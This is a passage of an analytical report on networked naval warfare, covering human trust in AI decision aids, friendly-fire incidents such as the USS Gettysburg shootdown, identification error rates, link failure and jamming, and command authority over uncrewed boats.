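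The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they heard it was still being tested (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction between the two. Relying more on well-tested tools is sensible, but it also means a misleading test report could do more harm to a well-trained crew.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their total for the public is 1,592 trials. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45% of rounds, there would be about 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the first answer.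 So the count probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

Rejecting correct information can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 despite correct information from the ship's combat system. Training that only teaches officers to distrust software could therefore replace mistakes caused by too much trust with mistakes like this one.

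### Does it help to show the software's reasons?

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this with students choosing uncrewed vehicles for 150 missions. For each mission, they compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. A program recommended one and was right 80% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the program gave each factor, and a detailed display added graphs of its calculations. If the program had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could find the mistake.

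In the first experiment, with 73 students, the detailed display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But it also made students more inclined to agree with the program in general, an effect of 0.54, and didn't make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad. In a second experiment, 88 students again accepted more correct advice with the detailed display, an effect of 0.46. The display also sped up their decisions but didn't improve their overall accuracy.

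The researchers also let students decide when to see the details, hoping they would study information more carefully if they had asked for it. Students chose the detailed display for 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, but this didn't improve their accuracy. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 students never chose it, and students rated their workload higher when they had to choose.

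Transparency can still help. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments on similar tasks, more transparency improved accuracy and trust while reducing decision time and workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also describes studies in which people accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that other studies found no benefit, or found that people became too ready to agree. A navy should therefore test a new display with both right and wrong advice, because a display that makes people agree more often will seem to work whenever the software is right.

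The evidence on showing the software's confidence is also mixed. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, which the National Academies report describes, adding the software's reasons improved correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty improved them by a further 2% and 14%. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information didn't improve accuracy in a task with uncrewed vehicles. One possible reason is that an officer can't tell what to check from a figure such as "85% confident". The figure can also be wrong for the same reason as the advice, for example if the software counted one report three times.

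The National Academies committee distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, which could give a crew something more specific to check. For an approaching boat, the display might include:

- **Data:** the last radar report is 12 seconds old, and all three reports come from the same radar.
- **Meaning:** the boat is probably a patrol boat but could be a fishing boat.
- **Future:** it will cross the convoy's path in six to ten minutes.
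- **Action:** a helicopter would probably arrive in time to identify it.

A crew also needs to know when the software is outside its limits. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decision aid that notifies a person when it doesn't have enough data to make a recommendation. Such a warning is harder to provide with a learned classifier, which may assign a wrong label with high confidence to a type of boat missing from its training data.

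Researchers disagree about when crews should get this information. Some want it on the screen in real time, because software that learns can change faster than people's understanding of it. Others think that people in combat are too busy to read it, so it belongs in training, briefings and reviews after a mission. The second group is mostly right when an officer has 15 seconds to approve a shot, because the officer might have time to notice that three reports share one source, but not to study how the classifier works.

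### Less work or less understanding?

There is a good case for using AI to reduce overload, because software can compare hundreds of tracks with flight plans, shipping records and radar histories, which a person can't do. The National Academies committee judged that AI would be most useful, and least likely to leave people unaware of what is happening, when it combines large amounts of information to help them understand events. That risk is highest when software carries out an entire job, from gathering the data to taking the action.

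A small study by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) illustrates how much time AI could save. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes to answer ten questions about identifying electronic equipment, using the official manual. An offline AI system took 7.1 minutes and matched their score of eight out of ten. In a separate task, the analysts rated the mental demand of writing a target report by hand at 6 out of 7. But the researchers have not yet tested analysts working with the AI, so the study can't show whether the AI would reduce their workload or improve their reports.

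One argument that the network doesn't help is that people can feel less busy because they are doing less of the thinking. On Britain's simulated warship, connecting the software agents reduced time pressure but also seemed to reduce the crew's awareness during planning and transit. The National Academies report cites a 2005 study in which air traffic controllers performed better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts. In a 1995 study, image analysts with an automatic target recogniser rarely did better than either the people or the machine alone. Today's software is far more capable, but these studies show that giving a skilled person a useful tool doesn't necessarily improve their combined performance.

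Software that reduces clutter on a crew's display can also hide important tracks. If it reduces 400 tracks to the 12 it ranks as most important, the officer can examine those 12 much more carefully, but won't see a missile that the software has misclassified as a bird and hidden. The officer needs a quick way to see the hidden tracks, and perhaps a random sample of them to check during quiet periods.

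The recent experiments by Kahn, Tatasciore, Smith, Wang and their colleagues all tested people one at a time, mostly students and university staff, so they can't show whether a network gives several crews the same understanding. A navy could test this by pausing an exercise and questioning the captains, pilots and commanders separately, including about objects the software had hidden from them. It could also run similar exercises with and without the software and compare the answers with what was actually there.

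## Why do networked forces still fire on their own aircraft?

Networked forces still fire on their own aircraft mainly because they recognise friends through a few shared systems, which can fail together without the crew noticing. Friendly aircraft also usually far outnumber enemy ones, so even a small error rate endangers many of them. The most detailed recent account of such a failure is the US Navy's investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet in December 2024. Since then, American forces have lost four more fighters in apparent friendly-fire incidents, all during the war with Iran.

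### The night of 21 December 2024

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times, which gives the fullest timeline of the incident, reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. Its times are in UTC, three hours behind Red Sea time, so the shooting took place early on 22 December there.

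The group launched airstrikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. An hour later the Link 16 data link went down and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise his concern.

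The defending jets then received orders to return to the carrier. As they returned, a new watch was taking over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat. The crew there believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared on the screens as "unknown", the team took them for cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg fired two Standard Missile-2s between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first was aimed at a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker. The jet's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, then saw it turn towards them. They ejected before it hit, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile was aimed at a jet that had just taken fuel from the tanker. Its crew lit their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reports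 that the missile deactivated before impact, but the published accounts don't establish whether anyone aborted it. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had labelled a cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

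Command by negation can fail this way because an engagement goes ahead if the superior is silent. An order to hold fire would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second shot. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped it.

### Six ways to recognise a jet

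The crew had several ways to recognise the returning jets. All of them were in poor condition that night, as Marine Corps Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe:

| Source of information | Condition |
|---|---|
| IFF replies from the jets | Intermittent faults for weeks |
| Positions the jets send over Link 16 | Degraded for weeks, with a three-hour outage that evening |
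| The cruiser's own radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| The E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Radar problems |
| The plan for the jets' return | Poorly understood aboard the cruiser |
| Radio calls | Some went unacknowledged |

The IFF system had several faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the encrypted military mode didn't appear, and some replies weren't matched to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). A jet could reply correctly to the coded query and still appear as unknown because the software didn't attach its reply to its track.

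Radar gaps can have a similar effect. Software that follows a jet continuously from take-off can keep the friendly label on its track, but if the radar loses the jet and finds it again ten minutes later, the software may start a new track with no identity.

Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage alone can't explain it. The investigators also listed a fault in how the ship handled the positions and identities that aircraft send over the link. They found that the crew wrongly expected both Link 16 and IFF to be working properly.

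Navy officials told TWZ that the Gettysburg's IFF problem involved how systems worked together and affected ships across the fleet. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. The investigators' findings make it hard to accept that equipment played no part. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists the malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the E-2D's radar.

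### Human and organisational causes

The new watch didn't know that IFF was malfunctioning, so it had no reason to doubt the "unknown" labels. A crew that knows about such a fault can ask for a radio check or compare a track with the landing schedule, but otherwise a missing reply looks like evidence of an enemy.

Yet the investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly. The investigators criticised the crew for failing to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

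The crew had had little chance to practise this with the rest of the strike group. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The ships had planned to train together at sea for ten days before deploying, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. One member of the group told investigators that they never had the chance to say that something didn't work and try another way.

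The Gettysburg rejoined the group on 18 December, three days before the strikes, and took no part in planning them. Many of its watchstanders didn't understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander hadn't fully approved it and not every unit had received it. The group did almost nothing about the IFF faults for weeks. Someone had to decide whether the cruiser could safely direct air defence in that condition, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

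### Whom the investigators blamed

The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

A captain is responsible for the ship's weapons whatever the network reports, so this verdict is consistent with Navy rules. But the investigators judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, which may have been much more than he had taken in by 11:25. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Replacing the captain would not have repaired the IFF software or given the group more time to train.

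U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on organisational problems, listing a lack of integrated training, forceful backup and cohesion. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, although faulty equipment had helped to hide the jets' identity.

The Navy heavily redacted the public version of the 152-page investigation, including many of the conclusions and any punishments, so outsiders can't fully check how the investigators divided the blame. Hodges's departure in January 2025 is also open to interpretation. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times adds that he had completed a standard two-year tour.

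### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms the mistake and reports that all six crew members survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

The official statement doesn't identify the weapon. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. US officials had not confirmed either account at the time.

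It was also unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF transponders on. A former Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should identify the aircraft by sight before firing. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, investigators would need to find out why that step failed three times. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, but that doesn't explain how anyone could mistake three large jets for drones.

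### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later US Central Command preliminarily attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, also reports that a full investigation is under way.

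The military has not said whether anything hit the F-16, according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). It also has not named the type of aircraft that targeted it. Iran's military headquarters says it was another F-16, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, but Iran is a party to the war and US officials have not confirmed the claim.

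Rzeczpospolita's *Czy USA zestrzeliły własny F-16 nad cieśniną Ormuz* relays a Fox News report that the F-16 was one of two jets hunting Iranian drones. Several senior commanders first heard that an Iranian missile had hit it. The mistake was understandable, because Iran had launched missiles nearby at about the same time, but it shows that even commanders can be wrong for hours about how an aircraft was lost.

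A US official told CNN that near misses between American forces had been common in the strait. Aircraft have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them, which makes it "hard to tell what's what", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. If that is right, records of the near misses could be more useful than another investigation of one loss, because they would also show how crews recognised friendly forces in time.

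The Pentagon has decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". No published facts about the Kuwait or Hormuz losses show that an AI system chose the target.

### Earlier cases from 1988 and 2003

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. One later explanation is that the network had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US aircraft descending elsewhere, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on the US aircraft.

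In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril* reports that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the battery's crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. The Defense Science Board later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

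The Vincennes crew made a mistake even though their system had the right data, while the Patriot crew trusted a system that was wrong. Telling crews to trust their equipment more, or less, would not have prevented both errors, so crews need to know when their equipment is likely to be wrong.

The board also noted that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

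### How 99% accuracy can be wrong half the time

Suppose a network holds 200 friendly tracks and 2 hostile ones, and software labels each as friendly or hostile. If the labels are 99% right, the software correctly marks 1.98 enemies as hostile on average, but also marks 2 friends as hostile. The second column shows what happens if a fault raises the error rate on friends to 5%:

| Average result | 1% of friends mislabelled | 5% of friends mislabelled |
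|---|---|---|
| Friends labelled hostile | 2 | 10 |
| Enemies labelled hostile | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Share of "hostile" labels on friends | 50% | 83% |

In this example, a "hostile" label is right only about half the time, and after the fault it is wrong five times out of six. An officer who hears that the software is 99% accurate may assume that the label is 99% likely to be right. For fewer than one in ten "hostile" labels to be on friends, the software would have to mislabel fewer than about one friend in 900.

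A "hostile" label from the same software would be much more reliable in a large attack. With 50 hostile tracks, 200 friendly ones and a 1% error rate, only about 4% of the tracks labeled hostile would be friendly. The most dangerous time for a returning pilot may therefore be the end of a raid, when few enemy missiles are left but the crew still expects more.

The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and people then judged them hostile. This seemed reasonable because the crew mistakenly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, in which case an unknown object flying towards the carrier would probably have been a threat. A better radar measurement of the jets' speed or position would not by itself have corrected that belief.

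### Why two checks may be only one

A second check can greatly reduce mistakes if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose IFF fails to recognise 5% of friendly aircraft, and a separate check, such as a radio call to each pilot, also misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both checks will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of friendly aircraft. Among 200 friendly aircraft, the expected number that go unrecognised falls from 10 to 0.5.

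Now suppose the second check is an officer reading the identity on a CEC display. CEC feeds IFF replies into its tracks, so if the ship's IFF has failed, the display may lack the same replies. In that case, both checks miss the same 5%, and 10 friendly aircraft are still at risk.

Even a small shared fault removes much of the benefit of using two checks. If one fault makes both checks miss 1% of friendly aircraft, and the rest of each check's 5% failure rate is independent, both will miss about 1.2%. That is more than four times the rate for fully independent checks, and it puts two or three of the 200 aircraft at risk.

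The positions that aircraft send over Link 16 don't depend on IFF, so they should have given the Gettysburg a second check, but that system also had a fault. The landing schedule would have been a third check, but the crew didn't understand the plan. A ship may have six sources of information and still have none that its watch can rely on. Before deciding how much to trust two sources that agree, the crew needs to know which equipment each one uses and whether it is working.

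### What AI could have changed

AI could have helped most by detecting that the identification (IFF) system was failing. A carrier's crew knows which of its aircraft are still in the air. If there were three, software could look for three friendly tracks. If it found none, but did find three unknown objects on the route back to the carrier, it could warn that the IFF system was probably at fault.

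Such a warning can be very strong evidence of a fault. If a working system failed to recognise one friendly aircraft in 50, and its failures were independent, it would fail on three jets in a row only once in 125,000 times. A single fault affecting all three is much more likely, unless three missiles are flying the same route. This comparison doesn't require machine learning, though learned models might recognise less obvious signs, such as a pattern of stale replies that usually comes before a failure.

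Rebellion Defense's Iris is designed to flag contradictions in a track's identity, but neither the company nor the Navy has published results showing how often it catches a misidentified friend. The evidence that it would help is therefore indirect. The Gettysburg investigators found that people had enough information to avoid the mistake, so software with the same information might have caught it too.

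A warning also has to change what people do. Members of the crew had known about the IFF faults for weeks, so another message might have had little effect. A more useful display would have shown the new watch, beside each unknown track, a note that a missing reply was no longer evidence of an enemy. The ship's procedures could also have required a radio check before firing on any unknown object near the return route. The check would have taken time, and the group did face cruise missiles that night, so the captain would have needed an exception for an object about to hit a ship.

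AI might instead have passed on the wrong identity faster and with more confidence. A classifier that treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility might have labelled the tanker "cruise missile, 97%". The figure would have looked like new evidence, although it came partly from the same fault. Faster recommendations could also have led to earlier shots, leaving even less time for the radio call to reach someone who could stop them.

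The evidence for this danger is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The Gettysburg investigators found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets also sometimes followed wrong AI advice about an aircraft's identity. None of this proves that AI would have made the Gettysburg's mistake more likely, since the incidents involved older automation and the cadets were not in combat.

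The Navy could compare the two effects by replaying recorded data from that night for watch teams with and without the software. Some versions should replace the jets with enemy missiles, because a tool that labelled every unknown object as friendly would pass a test with only friendly aircraft. Recordings from uneventful nights would show how often the tool raised false warnings. A crew that gets several false warnings every watch will probably start to ignore them, as the strike group did with the IFF faults.

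## What happens when the links fail or are deceived?

When the links fail, each ship and uncrewed craft carries on from the last information it received, and the separated parts of a group gradually end up with different task lists and different pictures of the situation. Uncrewed craft then follow rules that people set before the break. Deception can be worse, because the links keep working and the plan looks sound. Trials have shown that individual craft can work alone for days, but there is much less evidence about how a mixed group copes when it splits.

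### Why links fail

The simplest cause of link failure is distance. Most naval radio links need a nearly clear line between the antennas, so the Earth's curve limits their range as it limits radar's. An antenna 20 metres up on a ship can reach one 3 metres up on a small boat about 26 kilometres away. A relay aircraft at 8,000 metres could reach the same boat from roughly 375 kilometres, and a satellite could reach it from much farther, but the link would then depend on the relay.

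An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the frequencies that the receiver uses. In open air with similar antennas, the ratio of noise to signal at the receiver is

(P_J/P_S) × (d_S/d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. Suppose a destroyer transmits at 100 watts to a boat 20 kilometres away, and an enemy aircraft 40 kilometres from the boat jams at 1,000 watts. The noise is then 2.5 times as strong as the signal. If the boat comes within 10 kilometres of the destroyer, the ratio drops to about 0.6. Link 16 makes jamming harder by hopping between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power. Moving closer also helps, but the boat may have to abandon its task to do so.

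Satellite links can fail without enemy action. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen US Navy uncrewed vessels drifting off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests that April, Starlink had struggled with the amount of data needed to control several boats and aircraft at once. The Navy's safety report also blamed radios and a network system from two other suppliers. Bryan Clark, who co-wrote the Mosaic study, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage.

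Crews also break contact on purpose, because a transmission can reveal a ship's position. A silent ship can still listen, so it may receive a new plan without being able to accept or refuse it. Britain plans to test a similar one-way arrangement with an uncrewed submarine. Small sail-powered boats will listen for its acoustic signals so that it doesn't have to surface, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles*. From a distance, the rest of a group can't tell whether a ship is silent by choice or has sunk, so the group needs to agree beforehand how long a silence may last before anyone treats the ship as lost.

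### Two ships and four boats

Suppose a destroyer and a frigate share four uncrewed boats. At 09:00, Boat 1 is searching a northern strip of sea and Boat 3 a southern one. Boat 2 is following a trawler loitering over an undersea cable, and Boat 4 is on its way to inspect a drifting object that might be a mine. At 09:10, jamming splits the group. The destroyer can reach only Boats 1 and 2, and the frigate can reach only Boats 3 and 4.

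Boat 4 reaches the object at 09:20 and finds that it is a fishing float. The frigate's software marks the task as done, but the destroyer's software receives no report. At 09:40 it decides that the inspection is overdue, ranks a possible mine above a trawler, and sends Boat 2. By 10:00 the two lists look like this:

| Task | Destroyer's list | Frigate's list | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the object | Boat 2 on its way | Done by Boat 4 | Done |
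| Follow the trawler | Postponed | Boat 2 following | Nobody following |
| Search the north | Boat 1, half finished | Boat 1, just started | Half finished |

One missing report has caused the group to duplicate one task and leave another undone. The frigate has a spare boat that could follow the trawler, but the ship's software has not identified a need to send it.

The pictures also diverge. If the trawler can make 10 knots, then by 10:10 it could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres around the point where Boat 2 left it. The frigate last received the trawler's position at 09:10, so based on its information the area is four times as large. If the frigate's software assumes that Boat 2 is still following the trawler, it may instead draw a single line along the trawler's old course.

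Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, call the separated parts of a drone group "information islands". In their simulated rescue mission, drones had a radio range of 250 metres, and many were out of contact much of the time. *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026) models an even more isolated robot, which finds out that another robot has already done its task only when it arrives to do it.

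### When contact returns

If contact returns at 10:10, the software should first identify which tasks are finished. "Done" should override "assigned", regardless of the assignment's age or score, because nobody can undo an inspection. Boat 2 can then turn back and look for the trawler.

Competing claims to unfinished tasks are harder to resolve. *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026) lets the robot with the higher score keep the task. This rule is clear but can waste work. A boat that has travelled for an hour could lose its task just before arriving because another boat has a slightly better score. To avoid this, Liu and Zhang's method locks a task once a drone has started it or is on its final approach. It also discourages drones from taking distant tasks unless an urgent one is unattended. Each drone therefore tends to stay in its own area, which prevents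 many conflicts without any messages.

Their method completed about 80% of tasks. That was about 7 percentage points more than CBBA, the auction method described earlier, when both replanned during the mission, and about 20 points more than methods that try to agree on everything before moving. However, it required more messages and led to some wasted travel.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested six methods of assigning tasks on four simulated robots with ten targets and three kinds of message loss. When the robots had to agree on a plan before moving, two methods stayed reliable in every condition: one in which each robot predicts what its teammates will do, and DMCHBA, in which each robot rebuilds the table of costs and solves the whole assignment itself. An asynchronous version of CBBA became unreliable as messages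 were lost.

DMCHBA's reliability added little to route length. In missions with poor links, its longest routes averaged only about 1% longer than the best method's. However, the simulator never dropped the messages that robots used to avoid collisions, and a real jammer would disrupt those too.

After its links are restored, a naval group has more to reconcile than a team of delivery drones. The combined display may contain duplicate tracks, and fuel and ammunition figures will be out of date. Two captains may have issued conflicting orders, or one may have missed a change to the weapons control order. Software can merge the fuel figures, but a commander has to decide which orders still stand, and should do so before the software sends out new tasks.

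### Who commands the boats in the meantime?

A crewed ship that loses contact still has a captain with standing orders, but an uncrewed boat needs a rule for who commands it. The hardest case is the loss of the controlling ship, the subject of a November 2026 Shephard headline about who commands uncrewed systems "when the mothership goes down". Designers have three main options: authority can lapse, pass to a named successor, or continue within limits set beforehand.

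**Authority lapses.** The craft stops its task and goes home, circles or waits, as in civil aviation. FAA's *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016) counts a link as lost if either direction fails. If only the uplink fails, the operator may see the aircraft make a mistake but can't stop it. When only the downlink is lost, the aircraft may still obey commands, but the operator can't see what it is doing.

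When an uncrewed aircraft loses its control link, it flies a preprogrammed route, and its transponder may send the special code 7400. The controllers' instruction *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* requires the lost-link plan to include at least the route, altitudes, places to circle, communications procedures and points where the flight can end if recovery is impossible. NASA's *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* explains that the aircraft's behavior has to be predictable because controllers prevent collisions by working out where each aircraft will go next.

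The fallback can also fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from a base in Maryland. It should have returned, but it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way and entered restricted airspace near Washington. FlightGlobal reports that the Navy blamed a software anomaly and that the operator regained control by switching to another ground station. According to IEEE Spectrum, regaining control took about half an hour, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter.

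"Return home" has other problems at sea. A mother ship at 20 knots moves 37 kilometres in an hour, so the boat needs an agreed meeting place, and an enemy could follow it there. If the ship has sunk, the boat may have nowhere to return to. Admiral Caudle pointed out in October 2026 that forces in the Pacific may have to cross 5,000 nautical miles. That would take a boat six days at 35 knots, if it had the fuel. The most serious problem is that if every craft abandons its mission when it loses contact, a jammer can defeat the whole group without hitting anything.

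**A named successor takes over.** This keeps a person in charge and suits cases where the mother ship has been lost. In the example, the frigate's captain could take control of all four boats if the destroyer sank. The frigate would need compatible control equipment, the right codes, trained operators and a recent copy of the destroyer's task list. The Fire Scout's recovery shows the value of keeping a second control station ready.

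The destroyer may only have lost its radio. If so, Boat 2 could receive orders from two captains, each believing the other is out of action. Computer engineers often prevent this by letting only the side with a majority of the nodes give orders. Here each side has three of the six nodes, so neither could give orders.

A lease is a better solution. The group commander grants the destroyer authority over the boats for 30 minutes at a time. If the destroyer can't renew the lease, it must stop giving them new tasks, and the frigate may take over after 35 minutes. The extra five minutes allow for clock errors and delayed messages. But nobody can retask the boats during those five minutes, and a healthy destroyer may have to give up boats that it can still reach.

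**Authority continues within limits.** Before the link breaks, a commander might authorize Boat 2 to follow the trawler for six hours inside a marked area, but not to board it or fire. The boat can then finish useful work despite jamming. Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes a 192-hour mission off California by a T38 Devil Ray, an uncrewed boat that went about 400 nautical miles out, held its position and returned by itself, without an escort. The mission is good evidence of endurance, but it doesn't show that the boat can work without a link or when someone is trying to stop it.

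The US Navy is moving towards this option. Its Fighting Instructions of February 2026 use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do independently, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). The level depends partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings and work out what matters. The U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4*, a message from Caudle to the fleet, ties the level to "demonstrated situational competency". The message doesn't explain how a boat would demonstrate this, or whether the level should fall if a camera fails during a mission.

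The objection is that the situation can change while the boat is out of contact. A ceasefire may begin, or a friendly submarine may enter the area. Shorter time limits on the boat's orders reduce that risk but let jamming stop its work sooner. The limits can therefore differ by action. Following a trawler for six extra hours does little harm, while permission to fire could expire within minutes. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. A boat without a link can't ask, so it has to stop if it can't complete the engagement within those limits.

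These options work best together. The boats can continue low-risk tasks within limits, almost immediately lose permission to fire, and accept a successor's orders once the lease has run out. If no successor makes contact before the limits expire, they should head for an agreed meeting place that doesn't depend on the mother ship.

### When the data is false

Jamming is usually easy to notice because messages stop arriving, but false data arrives normally and the software plans with it. Spoofing, the imitation of satellite navigation signals, can give a ship the wrong position for itself. A sensor may report an object that isn't there, or someone with access to a database may change a track's identity or a ship's fuel level. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone and said it had given the aircraft a false position, though US officials blamed a malfunction.

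A false track can produce a bad plan without anything on the display looking wrong. In the earlier example of two interceptors defending a carrier and a supply ship, the best plan left an expected loss of 4.8. If a false track then shows a missile heading for another ship as valuable as the carrier, the solver assigns one interceptor to the missile threatening the carrier and the other to the false track, because that appears to prevent a loss of 7 points, compared with 4.2 for defending the supply ship. The true expected loss rises to 9 (3 for the carrier and 6 for the undefended supply ship), nearly twice as much as before.

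The software could have avoided this mistake by keeping an estimate of how likely the track was to be real. If that probability is q, an interceptor fired at the track is worth 7q. When q is below 60%, this is less than 4.2, and the solver would protect the supply ship instead. Software that simply labels the track "missile" discards the probability needed for this comparison.

Encryption and digital signatures help against outsiders. They can confirm that a frigate sent a message, but not that the position it reported was right. The network needs to check the position using a source that doesn't share the same weakness. A ship can compare its satellite position with its inertial navigation, which works from measured motion, and with radar bearings to the coast. Software can also check whether a second type of sensor should have detected a new object but didn't. If the results conflict, a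 captain can reasonably trust the data less, even without knowing who or what caused the error.

The United States also wants to use such methods. In 2024 Rear Admiral Doug Small, then head of Project Overmatch, called electronic warfare and cyber missions the "killer app" for uncrewed systems. He considered it critical to fit these systems with jammers and spoofers, according to Defense News' *Project Overmatch's Small says EW is 'killer app' for unmanned tech* (2024).

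### Chinese and Russian ideas about attacking networks

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's command network as a main target. In a 2018 study for RAND, Jeffrey Engstrom explains that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees modern war as a confrontation between "operational systems". In this view, a side wins by attacking key points and nodes in the other's system to disrupt, paralyse or destroy it, and doesn't have to annihilate the other's forces. Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, lists five parts of such a system: command, firepower, information confrontation, reconnaissance and support. In this theory, an enemy whose system stops working loses the will and ability to resist.

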